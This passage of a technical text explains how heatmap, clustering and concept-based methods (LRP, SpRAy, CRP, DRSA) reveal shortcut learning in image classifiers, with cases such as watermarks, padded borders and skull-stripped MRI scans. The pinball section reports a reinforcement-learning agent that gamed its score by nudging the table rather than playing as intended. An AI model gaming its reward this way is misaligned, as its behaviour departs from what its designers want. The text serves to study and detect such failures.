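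The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network, and its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes. Its heatmaps for boats marked the water in the lower part of the image. Boats in front of the water or the horizon could receive negative relevance because they covered the cue the classifier used. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it detected strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". The deep network still detected evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

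The shipwreck photograph works as a natural intervention test because it shows a boat without the usual water. However, one photograph cannot give an error rate, and this one differs from ordinary boat pictures in more than the missing water. Pasting many boats onto land and water backgrounds, as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds, would separate the effect of the water from the effects of the other differences.

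The ratio helps in choosing which classes to examine first, but a high value doesn't mean most of the relevance lies outside the object. In the example with μ = 3, 40 of the 70 units were inside the box. The ratio uses means per pixel, so a small, intense cue has a large effect on it. The boxes are also imprecise. The box around an aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off contains a lot of sky, and relevance there counts as relevance on the object.

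A classifier with a low ratio can still use a poor strategy. The Fisher vector classifier used little context for sheep, but it recognised them by the texture of the wool, regardless of the animal's exact shape. The deep network put more relevance on the outline, and its average precision was about 24 points higher. A woolly blanket would be a better test of the Fisher vector classifier than a sheep on an unusual background.

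### The pinball agent that did not use the flippers

A model can also learn a shortcut when it is trained on a game score instead of labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks that play Atari games. Each network receives the last four screen frames and estimates the long-term reward of each action. LRP starts from the estimate for the chosen action and assigns relevance to the pixels.

In Video Pinball, the network scored higher than human players. Its heatmaps marked the ball and the places where the ball could score, but not the flippers, which a player normally uses to keep the ball on the table. The recorded games showed that the agent instead controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty for excessive shaking.

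The heatmaps also helped to show the order of the agent's strategy. Relevance was first on a pipe at the top right. The agent steered the ball through this pipe four times, which earned an extra ball. During these passes, relevance also appeared on the icons that counted them. After the fourth pass, relevance moved to a pipe at the top left, and the agent bounced the ball through it repeatedly to collect points.

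Here the hypothesis came from the heatmap, and the recorded play supported it. An intervention test could have gone further by erasing the flippers from the screen and checking whether the agent still chose the same actions.

Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the goal. The agent maximised its score within the rules of the program, which is what its training rewarded. If the goal was to play pinball as people do, the strategy is invalid. It would fail on a physical table that tilts after a few strong movements, and Lapuschkin and colleagues add that an update to the game's nudging rules could stop the strategy from working.

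Relevance in an unexpected place can equally reveal a good strategy. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, they followed six networks through 200 stages of training. They measured

relative relevance = (share of relevance on the object) / (share of the screen the object covers).

A ball that receives 10% of the relevance and covers 0.5% of the screen has a value of 20. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle. After roughly 40 stages, it also rose at the sides of the wall, where the networks were digging tunnels to send the ball behind the bricks, as skilled human players do. Sensitivity analysis gave no signal for the tunnels, so it would have missed the change in strategy.

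### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's scans

Medical images often contain cues that are less clearly irrelevant than the horse tag, which had nothing to do with horses. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied what networks use to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in a widely used collection of MRI scans. They suspected that the networks were influenced by skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software deletes everything outside the brain and so creates a sharp artificial edge.

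The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Each person's scans all went into the same part of the data, so a network could not gain accuracy by recognising people it had seen in training. Tinauer and colleagues prepared eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the grey values. The other three turned every point black or white, each at a different brightness threshold, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept much of the brain's shape. They ran 30 training sessions for each version.

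| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten points on the original scans. After skull-stripping, removing the grey values made little difference. In the LRP heatmaps for skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance was at the boundary of the brain tissue. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the volume and shape of the brain and on features introduced by skull-stripping, and they call this a Clever Hans effect.

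The results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease that doctors already use, so a network that measures volume has not necessarily taken a shortcut. The artificial edge is more suspicious, but it also traces the outline of the brain, so it carries valid information about shrinkage. Networks also reached 78.0% on black-and-white scans that still included the skull, so most of the improvement was possible without the artificial edge.

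Tinauer and colleagues trained new networks for each version, so the accuracies show that a network can do without grey-white contrast, but not whether the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans used it. An intervention test would keep that network fixed and change its input, for example by moving the artificial edge slightly outwards while leaving the brain unchanged. The heatmaps can't show whether the network used the contrast either, because the z⁺-rule, which produced them, may mark strong edges regardless of class.

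### When nobody knows what to look for

In each of these cases, someone noticed a pattern and understood it. Adebayo and colleagues object that explanations may fail to help people do this. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. An explanation might not alert her to the problem.

They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding one of three cues to the images of a single class: a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the cue. They then tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept chosen by the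 user, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test LRP.

The attribution methods usually marked the tag when it was visible in the image. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity measure, to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But the methods also marked the tag for models that did not rely on it. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. Some of this may come from SSIM, which gives a perfect score to patches that are blank in both images. Even so, an analyst could not tell from these heatmaps which of the two models relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

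Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by comparing the heatmaps of the clean and faulty models on images that did not contain it. They concluded that the attribution methods gave no clear warning of a tag or stripes. In the tag experiments, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak on their scale. The heatmaps therefore differed, but an engineer with a single model has no clean version to compare it with, and would not know that a tag caused the difference.

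They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when participants were told about possible spurious cues. Only people who received this warning and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2.

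An earlier experiment partly shows how far this applies to LRP. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which all the birds were on sky backgrounds and all the dogs were in bamboo forests. The network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed the shortcut. The heatmaps of two LRP variants had similarities of 0.65 and 0.69 to an ideal map of the background, compared with 0.62 for plain gradients and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. LRP therefore performed about as well as related methods on a large, visible cue that the experimenters had chosen.

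The accompanying study of 54 people included three gradient methods but not LRP. With these methods, some participants still recommended the faulty model, although most said that the heatmaps marked the wrong part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images.

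Nobody knew about the tag in the horse images beforehand, but LRP could still expose it because it appeared in a fifth of them and was readable once someone looked. In the stricter test, where the analyst sees only images without the cue, LRP should do no better, because an absent tag contributes nothing to the score. The objection is therefore strongest for rare cues and for cues that people can't see in a heatmap, such as blur. A manual search can also miss a visible cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps from all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, but noticed that the deep network used the padding around aeroplane images only after clustering the heatmaps.

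*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It too evaluates explanations by comparing models with and without the spurious correlation. This comparison can show that an explanation contains information about the cue, which is a weaker result than showing that a person can recognise the cue from one model's heatmaps.

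### Why relevance on a cue is not proof

A heatmap and an intervention test can disagree, and each combination has a different reading.

| | Editing the cue changes the prediction | Editing the cue changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance on the cue | The model relies on the cue in these images | The cue is redundant here, or the heatmap is wrong |
| No visible relevance on the cue | The heatmap missed the cue | No sign of reliance in these images |

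Relevance on a cue does not prove that a model relies on it harmfully. Adebayo and colleagues tested clean models whose heatmaps marked tags even though adding the tag rarely changed the predictions. A correct heatmap can also mark a cue that does no harm in that image. In the invented classifier's photograph, the horse shape alone was enough for the right answer. The harm appears in other images, such as a car with a tag or a partly hidden horse without one. Even a cue that decides the prediction may be legitimate, as brain volume probably is.

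A network can also rely on a shortcut that its heatmaps don't reveal. Contributions from the cue can cancel, the sampled images may not contain the cue, or the cue may lie on the object itself. In the hair colour task, where blond men were rare, a network could infer gender partly from the hairstyle. The relevance would then fall on the hair, as it should for a sensible hair colour classifier, and the heatmap would look normal. A heatmap shows which regions the network used, but often not which property of those regions it used.

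For such a cue, an analyst can edit the property instead of a region, for example by changing the hairstyle but keeping the colour. The edit must not change anything else that predicts the label, which is much harder to ensure for gender than for a tag. Comparing group accuracies on unedited photographs avoids this problem.

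## Screening a whole dataset by clustering heatmaps

Finding a rare cue by hand can mean looking at hundreds of heatmaps per class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their 2019 study of the horse photographs, sorts all the heatmaps of a class into clusters so that the analyst only has to look at a few from each. Photographs with a source tag can show very different scenes, but their heatmaps look alike because the relevance is in the same corner.

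### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy has six steps.

1. Compute a heatmap of the class's score for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 by 20 grid over each and added up the relevance in every cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each heatmap has links to the heatmaps most like it.
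4. Turn the graph into a matrix called the graph Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Look for a gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates the number of clusters, and assign each heatmap to a cluster.
6. Inspect images and heatmaps from each cluster.

For step 3, let w_ij be the similarity between heatmaps i and j. In the simplest version, w_ij is 1 if either heatmap is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 if not. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images. The degree of a heatmap is the sum of its similarities,

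d_i = Σ_j w_ij,

and the Laplacian is

L = D − W,

where W contains the similarities and D has the degrees on its diagonal. SpRAy normally uses a normalized version,

L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. Normalizing makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes.

The eigenvalues count clusters for the following reason. Give every heatmap i a number v_i. Then

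vᵀLv = Σ w_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is zero only if heatmaps with a link between them always have the same number. If the graph consists of several groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there is one zero eigenvalue per group. The normalized Laplacian has the same number of zeros.

Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups. A few links between groups raise some of the zero eigenvalues slightly, so the analyst looks for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the eigengap. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial points scattered around four centres. When the points stay close to the centres, the four smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero. With twice the spread, they are slightly larger and the gap is still clear. With four times the spread, the groups overlap so much that the gap disappears.

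### An example with four heatmaps

Suppose a class has four images. Heatmaps 1 and 2 mark the horse, and heatmaps 3 and 4 mark the source tag. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs, and no heatmap has a link to itself. Every degree is then 1, so D is the identity matrix and L_sym = I − W. Its rows are

- (1, −1, 0, 0)
- (−1, 1, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 1, −1)
- (0, 0, −1, 1)

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives zero, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, −1) doubles the vector. The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the gap after the second indicates two strategies.

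The eigenvectors before the gap also show which group each heatmap belongs to. Here, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero give heatmaps 1 and 2 the coordinates (1, 0) and heatmaps 3 and 4 the coordinates (0, 1). These coordinates are called the spectral embedding. With thousands of heatmaps, a clustering algorithm such as k-means finds the groups in the embedding. Methods such as t-SNE or UMAP can also plot it in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together.

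If the similarity across pairs is 0.1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the largest gap still comes after the second.

A gap shows that a model uses different strategies for different images of a class, but not whether any of those strategies is wrong. A model that uses the same shortcut for every image could produce a single cluster and no gap.

### Four strategies for recognising a horse

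On the horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- a source tag in a landscape-format photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

SpRAy found the tag without anyone pointing it out, but it split one shortcut into two clusters, probably because it compares heatmaps cell by cell and the tag appears in different cells depending on the photograph's format. A cue that could appear anywhere in the image might not form a cluster.

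Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. The largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single group, and the arrangement of the photographs followed colour and composition. The deep network's heatmaps also formed a single group, as expected if the network did not use the tag.

Comparing accuracies would not have singled out this class, because the two models performed almost equally well on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that both models detected more horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, but the heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, which may explain why the deep network also detected more horses in them.

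They ranked the 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue to decide which to examine, since a low value suggests that the heatmaps nearly separate into groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. The boat heatmaps formed one main group and one or two weakly connected smaller ones, in which the relevance lay on the water.

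The same procedure can divide a recording into phases. In about 95 seconds of Video Pinball, the heatmaps formed three main clusters. One covered the opening phase at the top right, and the other two divided the later scoring phase by whether the ball was high or low on the screen. Clustering the screen frames instead gave many more small groups, because the frames also included details that did not matter to the agent.

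### The aeroplane network and the padded border

SpRAy's most useful result in this study was for the deep network, which had looked sound in the comparison on horses. Clustering the aeroplane heatmaps gave unusually large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, the relevance was along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The edges came from how Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they scaled the longer side to 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this adds smooth blue strips above and below the photograph. The network had learned to use such strips as evidence for "aeroplane".

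Neither manual inspection nor the outside-to-inside ratio had revealed this. The ratio for the class was low because most of the relevance was on the aeroplanes.

They then tested the hypothesis by preparing the same photographs in five other ways. Four filled the strips with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, one random colour or random noise, and the fifth cropped the photograph to a square so that it needed no padding. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane photographs, noise the most and sky blue the least. A single random colour lowered the score less than noise did, which suggests that the network responded to smoothness as well as to blue.

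For photographs without an aeroplane, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The plain colour had a larger effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape-format photographs, which need strips above and below, than on the roughly 900 portrait-format ones, which need strips at the sides. Photographs of the sky usually leave out rooftops and the ground, so a smooth top and bottom were associated with aeroplanes in the training data.

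These tests matter because the αβ-rule used for the heatmaps, with α = 2 and β = 1, can produce heatmaps that change too little with the class being explained. The score changes confirm that the padding counted towards "aeroplane" in particular, but they are averages and do not show how many predictions would change. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the network could raise many false alarms if a camera watched an empty sky.

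### Ranking a thousand classes

An analyst can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but not those of 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced the visual comparison with a score for how well the clusters of a class separate in the spectral embedding. The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which the cluster centres lie far apart and the members of each cluster lie close together.

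In one dimension, the idea reduces to a ratio:

separability = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)² / Σ_k Σ_(x in cluster k) (x − μ_k)²,

where μ_k is the mean of cluster k and μ is the overall mean. Suppose one cluster contains the points 0 and 2 and the other contains 10 and 12. The means are 1 and 11, the overall mean is 6, and the ratio is (25 + 25) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 12.5. If the second cluster contains 3 and 5 instead, the ratio is 4.5 / 4, or about 1.1. Since the right number of clusters is unknown, Anders and colleagues compute a normalized score for several clusterings and call the average τ. A high τ marks a class for inspection.

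They first tested τ on handwritten digits, where they could control the shortcut. For each of ten networks, they coloured 20% of the training images of a single digit. To measure how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every validation image. Accuracy on uncoloured validation images was 98% to 99%.

SpRAy gave high scores for six of the ten digits. For five of them, the network's accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, so it had relied heavily on colour. For the sixth, the digit 1, colour confused the network comparatively little. SpRAy clearly missed the problem with the digit 8, where τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured images for an 8. A low score can therefore be wrong even when a fifth of the class's images contain the cue.

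Anders and colleagues then ranked the ImageNet classes for a VGG-16 network and inspected 103 of them by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They identified possible shortcuts using their own judgement of what belonged to each class. Among the top 20, a higher τ was a good indicator of a possible shortcut. In the other two sets it did little better than chance, and even some classes with very low scores contained a shortcut. τ is therefore useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score does not show that a class is free of shortcuts.

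### What turned up in ImageNet

The clusters led to shortcut candidates in many classes. The table gives the main examples.

| ImageNet class | What the images in the cluster share |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same lid, rendered from the same angle on white, with different patterns |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, or a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right |
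| Stole | Mannequin heads, or rounded image corners |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Jigsaw puzzle | A pattern of puzzle-piece outlines |
| Ocarina | A coloured pattern |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

They also report coloured plasters in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images, and shirt collars in Adience, a collection of face photographs on which they trained a network to predict gender.

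An artifact can form a distinct cluster and still have little effect on predictions. Anders and colleagues tested several candidates by adding each artifact to every validation image from a set of 100 classes. The puzzle pattern made accuracy collapse. The garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect, although its cluster was well separated from the other images and the heatmaps marked it clearly. The watermark in Latin letters also had little effect. It appears in many classes, which makes it less informative about cartons, and Anders and colleagues suggest that cropping often removed it during training.

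It is also debatable whether the puzzle pattern is a valid feature or an artifact. Piece outlines are what make a picture a jigsaw puzzle, so a network that uses them may be doing the right thing. But the pattern could be called an artifact because many images contain the same digital pattern laid over an ordinary picture.

A cluster does not show which shared property the network uses. All the stole images with rounded corners also show the same person wearing the same blue stole. The cluster could have formed because of the corners, the person, the stole or some combination. An analyst would have to edit each feature separately to find out.

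Anders and colleagues tested whether looking for unusual activations could replace clustering heatmaps. They used a method for detecting backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in training images while changing their labels, and added a small grey patch to some images in a dataset of little photographs. In the backdoor version, 10% of all images had the patch and the false label "airplane", and the method ranked all of these above the clean images. In the Clever Hans version, 25% of the real aeroplane images had the patch, and the ranking was hardly better than random. The patched images were less unusual in this version because they also contained an aeroplane, whereas only the patch connected the falsely labelled images to "airplane". The experiment shows that this alternative fails to detect the Clever Hans patch, but it gives no SpRAy result on the same images, so it doesn't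 show that SpRAy would succeed.

### Clustering relevance inside the network

The heatmaps in these examples were at the pixel level, where the same cue looks different if its position or shape changes. Deeper layers respond to more abstract features, so Anders and colleagues also ran SpRAy on the relevances in several hidden layers of VGG-16. To find which cluster was responsible for a high τ, they left out one cluster at a time and checked how far τ fell.

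The best layer for separating a cue depended on the cue. Laptop lids and the grey border of the mountain bike images separated best at the pixel level, where they are nearly the same in every affected image. The swimming trunks class had its highest score at the fourth layer. The third most separable of the 32 clusters at that layer consisted of men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be enough to identify them. The two more separable clusters contained ordinary, similar pictures of swimming trunks, so an analyst who checked only the top cluster would have missed the shortcut.

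Delzer and Bender give another reason to use hidden layers. Two cues that cover the same pixels, such as a background's texture and its colour, overlap in an ordinary heatmap but may activate different neurons. However, people can't read a heatmap of a deep layer directly, so they have to work out what a cluster means from its images. They also have one more setting to choose.

### A test with ten exceptions per group

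Many methods for correcting a model, including the ClArC family, need each image labelled by whether it contains the shortcut feature. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare.

Four of the five datasets had 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version of a dataset, each class had 490 images that followed the shortcut and 10 that broke it (8 for training and 2 for validation). In the asymmetric version, the cue divided one class evenly, and only the other class had a group of 10. The fifth dataset, Follicles, had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task was to recognise their stage of development, the cue was size, and the smallest group had 117 images.

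Delzer and Bender tried several hidden layers and numbers of eigenvectors, different ways of shrinking the relevances, and four clustering algorithms. They looked at t-SNE and UMAP maps and, where necessary, labelled clusters by hand in ViRelAy, an interactive viewer that shows the map alongside the images and heatmaps, so a person can select a group of points and see what they have in common. They used a dataset's labels in their experiments only if they judged the labels good enough.

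| Dataset | Shortcut feature | Usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | Both versions |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | One version |
| Tissue images | Colour cast of the hospital | Asymmetric version only |
| Hair colour | Gender | Neither version |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | Yes |

(The paper's text and its results table disagree about which version of the smiling dataset worked. The accuracy of the uncorrected model in the table matches the symmetric one.)

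Even when SpRAy's labels were usable, they could still be poor. For the watermark, one correction method reached an average group accuracy of 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with the true labels.

Even the usable labels sometimes took extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender knew the cue and could recognise a good result, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced it. This matters most for SpRAy's original purpose of finding unknown shortcuts, because the user then has no correct labels to tune against.

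### Why rare and gradual cues are hard to cluster

The rarer a group is, the more strongly its cue has to change the heatmap for the group to separate, because its members have few possible neighbours of their own kind. In a class of 500 images with 10 exceptions, the logarithm rule gives each heatmap about 6 neighbours. The exceptions form a separate group only if each has all 6 neighbours among the other 9 exceptions and no ordinary image has an exception as a neighbour. If the cue had no effect on the heatmap, an exception would have only 0.1 neighbours of its own kind on average. For a cue present in 100 of the 500 images, like the horse tag, the average would be 1.2.

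The exceptions may not share a strategy either. If a network has memorised each of the 8 training images in a small group by a different, unrelated detail, their heatmaps may not look alike.

When groups are this unequal, labels can also be useless despite a low error rate. Suppose SpRAy finds all 10 exceptions but mistakenly adds 20 of the 490 ordinary images. Only 4% of the ordinary images are mislabelled, but these 20 make up two thirds of the images labelled as exceptions, so a correction method trained on that group would learn mostly from the wrong examples.

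A gradual cue causes a different problem. The watermark's opacity could take any value from 0 to 1, and Delzer and Bender divided the images at 0.5. Images with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 have different labels but may have almost the same heatmap. Images of intermediate opacity then connect the faint watermarks to the bold ones through a chain of close neighbours, leaving no natural boundary between clusters.

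In the example with four heatmaps, if the similarity across pairs rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The largest gap now comes after the first eigenvalue, so SpRAy would detect only one strategy, although heatmaps within a pair are still twice as similar as heatmaps across pairs.

SpRAy can still work when a cue varies gradually, since it produced usable labels for background brightness in both versions. The brightness fills most of the image and the network relied on it almost completely, so its effect on the relevances may have been large enough to create a boundary between clusters. The watermark covers only one corner of a face photograph, and the network might also use the mouth.

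Reliance on gender is hard to detect by clustering heatmaps. The features that indicate gender appear in different combinations across photographs, and one of them, hair, is also the valid basis for the task. The heatmaps of men and women may therefore differ in many small ways without forming two clusters. Delzer and Bender add that the photographs' attribute labels contain errors.

The tissue images suggest that SpRAy can benefit from a balance between images with and without the cue. It failed when each class had only 10 exceptions but worked when the hospital's colour cast split one class into two groups of 250. If the results table is right, the smiling faces do not follow this pattern, so balance cannot be the only factor. An analyst who already suspects a cue can improve the balance by adding photographs without it before running SpRAy, but cannot do this for an unknown cue without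 knowing which photographs to add.

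## Finding shortcuts that have no fixed place in the image

SpRAy separates strategies by where the relevance falls, which may be why Delzer and Bender got no usable groups from it when the shortcut was gender. Other cues also occupy the same pixels as valid evidence, and a heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not what the network recognised in them. For example, a reddish colour cast covers a skin lesion and the rest of the photograph, and the texture of an animal's fur lies on the animal.

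*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that estimates age from faces. The heatmaps for three people all mark the eyes, but the evidence is large irises for the 3 to 7 group, the visible white of the eye for the 25 to 32 group, and wrinkles for the over-60s. The paper's method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), separates these kinds of evidence by following the relevance through chosen parts of the network.

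### Restricting the backward pass to chosen channels

A convolutional layer consists of channels. Each channel looks for one pattern at every position, so one might respond to light colours and another to long strands of hair, wherever they appear. CRP runs LRP as usual down to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of all channels outside a chosen set C to zero, and then continues to the pixels. For a neuron i just below that layer,

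R_i(C) = Σ_(j in C) (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

This is LRP-0 with fewer terms in the sum, and other propagation rules can replace the fraction. If the rules conserve relevance, the values in a channel's heatmap add up to that channel's relevance, and the heatmaps for all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

Suppose a hair colour classifier gives "blond" a score of 5, with a relevance of 3 for its light-colour channel and 2 for its long-hair channel. Suppose also that only two pixels contribute, one at the crown of the head and one at the shoulder. The crown pixel supplies two thirds of the light-colour channel's sum and a quarter of the long-hair channel's sum.

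| Pixel | Through the colour channel | Through the length channel | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shoulder | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The ordinary heatmap marks both pixels equally, but the split shows that 2 of the 5 points came from hair length, which could be a proxy for gender.

### Describing a channel by the images where it matters

In the example, the analyst already knew what each channel responds to. Analysts usually learn this through activation maximization, which selects the images that activate a channel most strongly. But a channel can be very active in an image without affecting the network's output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore introduced relevance maximization, which selects the images where the channel has the most relevance for a chosen class. They crop these images to the parts highlighted in the channel's own heatmap.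 One channel can have different example images for different classes.

They tried this on an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The most activating images for the channels involved suggested only "white strokes", while the most relevant images showed white strokes in written characters. One of these channels was also relevant to similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, but it had legitimate uses too, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. After switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they concluded that it had helped the network recognise the safe but had not been decisive.

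Relevance can also distinguish channels that look like duplicates. In one network, several channels responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. A channel for typical keyboard keys counted towards "laptop" and against "remote control", while two channels for round buttons did the opposite.

In a network that classified faces as male or female, a heatmap showed negative relevance for "female" on a woman's yellow collar, but it was unclear whether the colour or the collar itself was responsible. With CRP, the example images for the channels involved showed shirt collars in general, which suggests that the network treated collars as evidence of a man.

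Looking through every channel would take a long time, but few of them matter for any one image. In a late VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, 100 channels accounted for 95% of the positive relevance on average. Switching off only the 20 most relevant channels reduced the network's confidence by 95%.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained one network that relied on a black border around the image and one that did not, and asked 25 participants per method whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised an effect in 89.1% of cases and its absence in 72.6%. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. They knew which cue to look for, and the border was always in the same place, so the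 study does not show that people can discover an unknown cue that overlaps with the object.

### Learning directions that separate the relevance

A concept does not always have a channel of its own. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, introduced Disentangled Relevant Subspace Analysis (DRSA), which learns combinations of channels instead. It divides a layer's activation space into several subspaces, each with its own set of directions, and all the directions are at right angles to one another. Let a contain the activations and let c contain each neuron's relevance per unit of activation, c_j = R_j / a_j. If the columns of the matrix U_k are the directions of subspace k, its relevance is

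R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c).

The relevances of all the subspaces add up to the relevance of the layer. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and each has a relevance of 1 per unit of activation, so their total relevance is 4. A direction that weights the neurons equally receives (3 + 1) × (1 + 1) / 2 = 4. The direction for the difference between them receives (3 − 1) × (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. A method that uses only activations could still select this second direction, because the activations may vary a lot along it even though the network's output doesn't depend on it.

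DRSA adjusts the directions until each subspace has especially high relevance in some of the images, and it favours spreading the relevance across the subspaces. An analyst then inspects a few images for each subspace. DRSA needs no labels to find these subspaces, whereas a concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept that someone has labelled in advance.

Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA on the watermark of Chinese characters in the ImageNet class "carton". They learned four subspaces in a middle layer of VGG-16, and the heatmaps for one of them marked the characters. They labelled 100 other carton photographs by hand, 42 of which had the watermark, and ranked all 100 by the relevance of that subspace.

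The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the watermark ranks above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. DRSA reached 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster. Of the 2,436 possible pairs (42 × 58) of one image with the watermark and one without, DRSA ordered about 2,214 correctly and the best SpRAy cluster about 2,051.

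This advantage is modest and was measured on one class and one network. The comparison used a version of SpRAy with k-means and four clusters instead of the original spectral clustering. The watermark also usually appears in the centre of the image, which suits SpRAy. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger advantage when the cue moves around, but this test could not confirm that.

The broader evaluation of DRSA also doesn't show whether it can separate cues that share the same pixels, because subspaces score better when they mark different places. The evaluation removes the image patches that each of the four subspaces marks as most relevant and measures how quickly the class score falls. On VGG-16, DRSA scored 2.81 and random subspaces scored 4.07, where lower is better.

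Subtracting the watermark subspace's relevance from the class score also gives a simple correction.

### Summarising a class by its typical strategies

CRP explains one image at a time. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced, summarises a whole class:

1. For every training image in the class, compute the relevance of each channel in one layer. This gives a list of numbers that describes what the network used, without the positions.
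2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to these lists. The model describes the data as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread.
3. Treat each centre as a prototype, meaning a typical strategy, and inspect its most relevant channels and the images closest to it.
4. Compare a new image with the nearest prototype.

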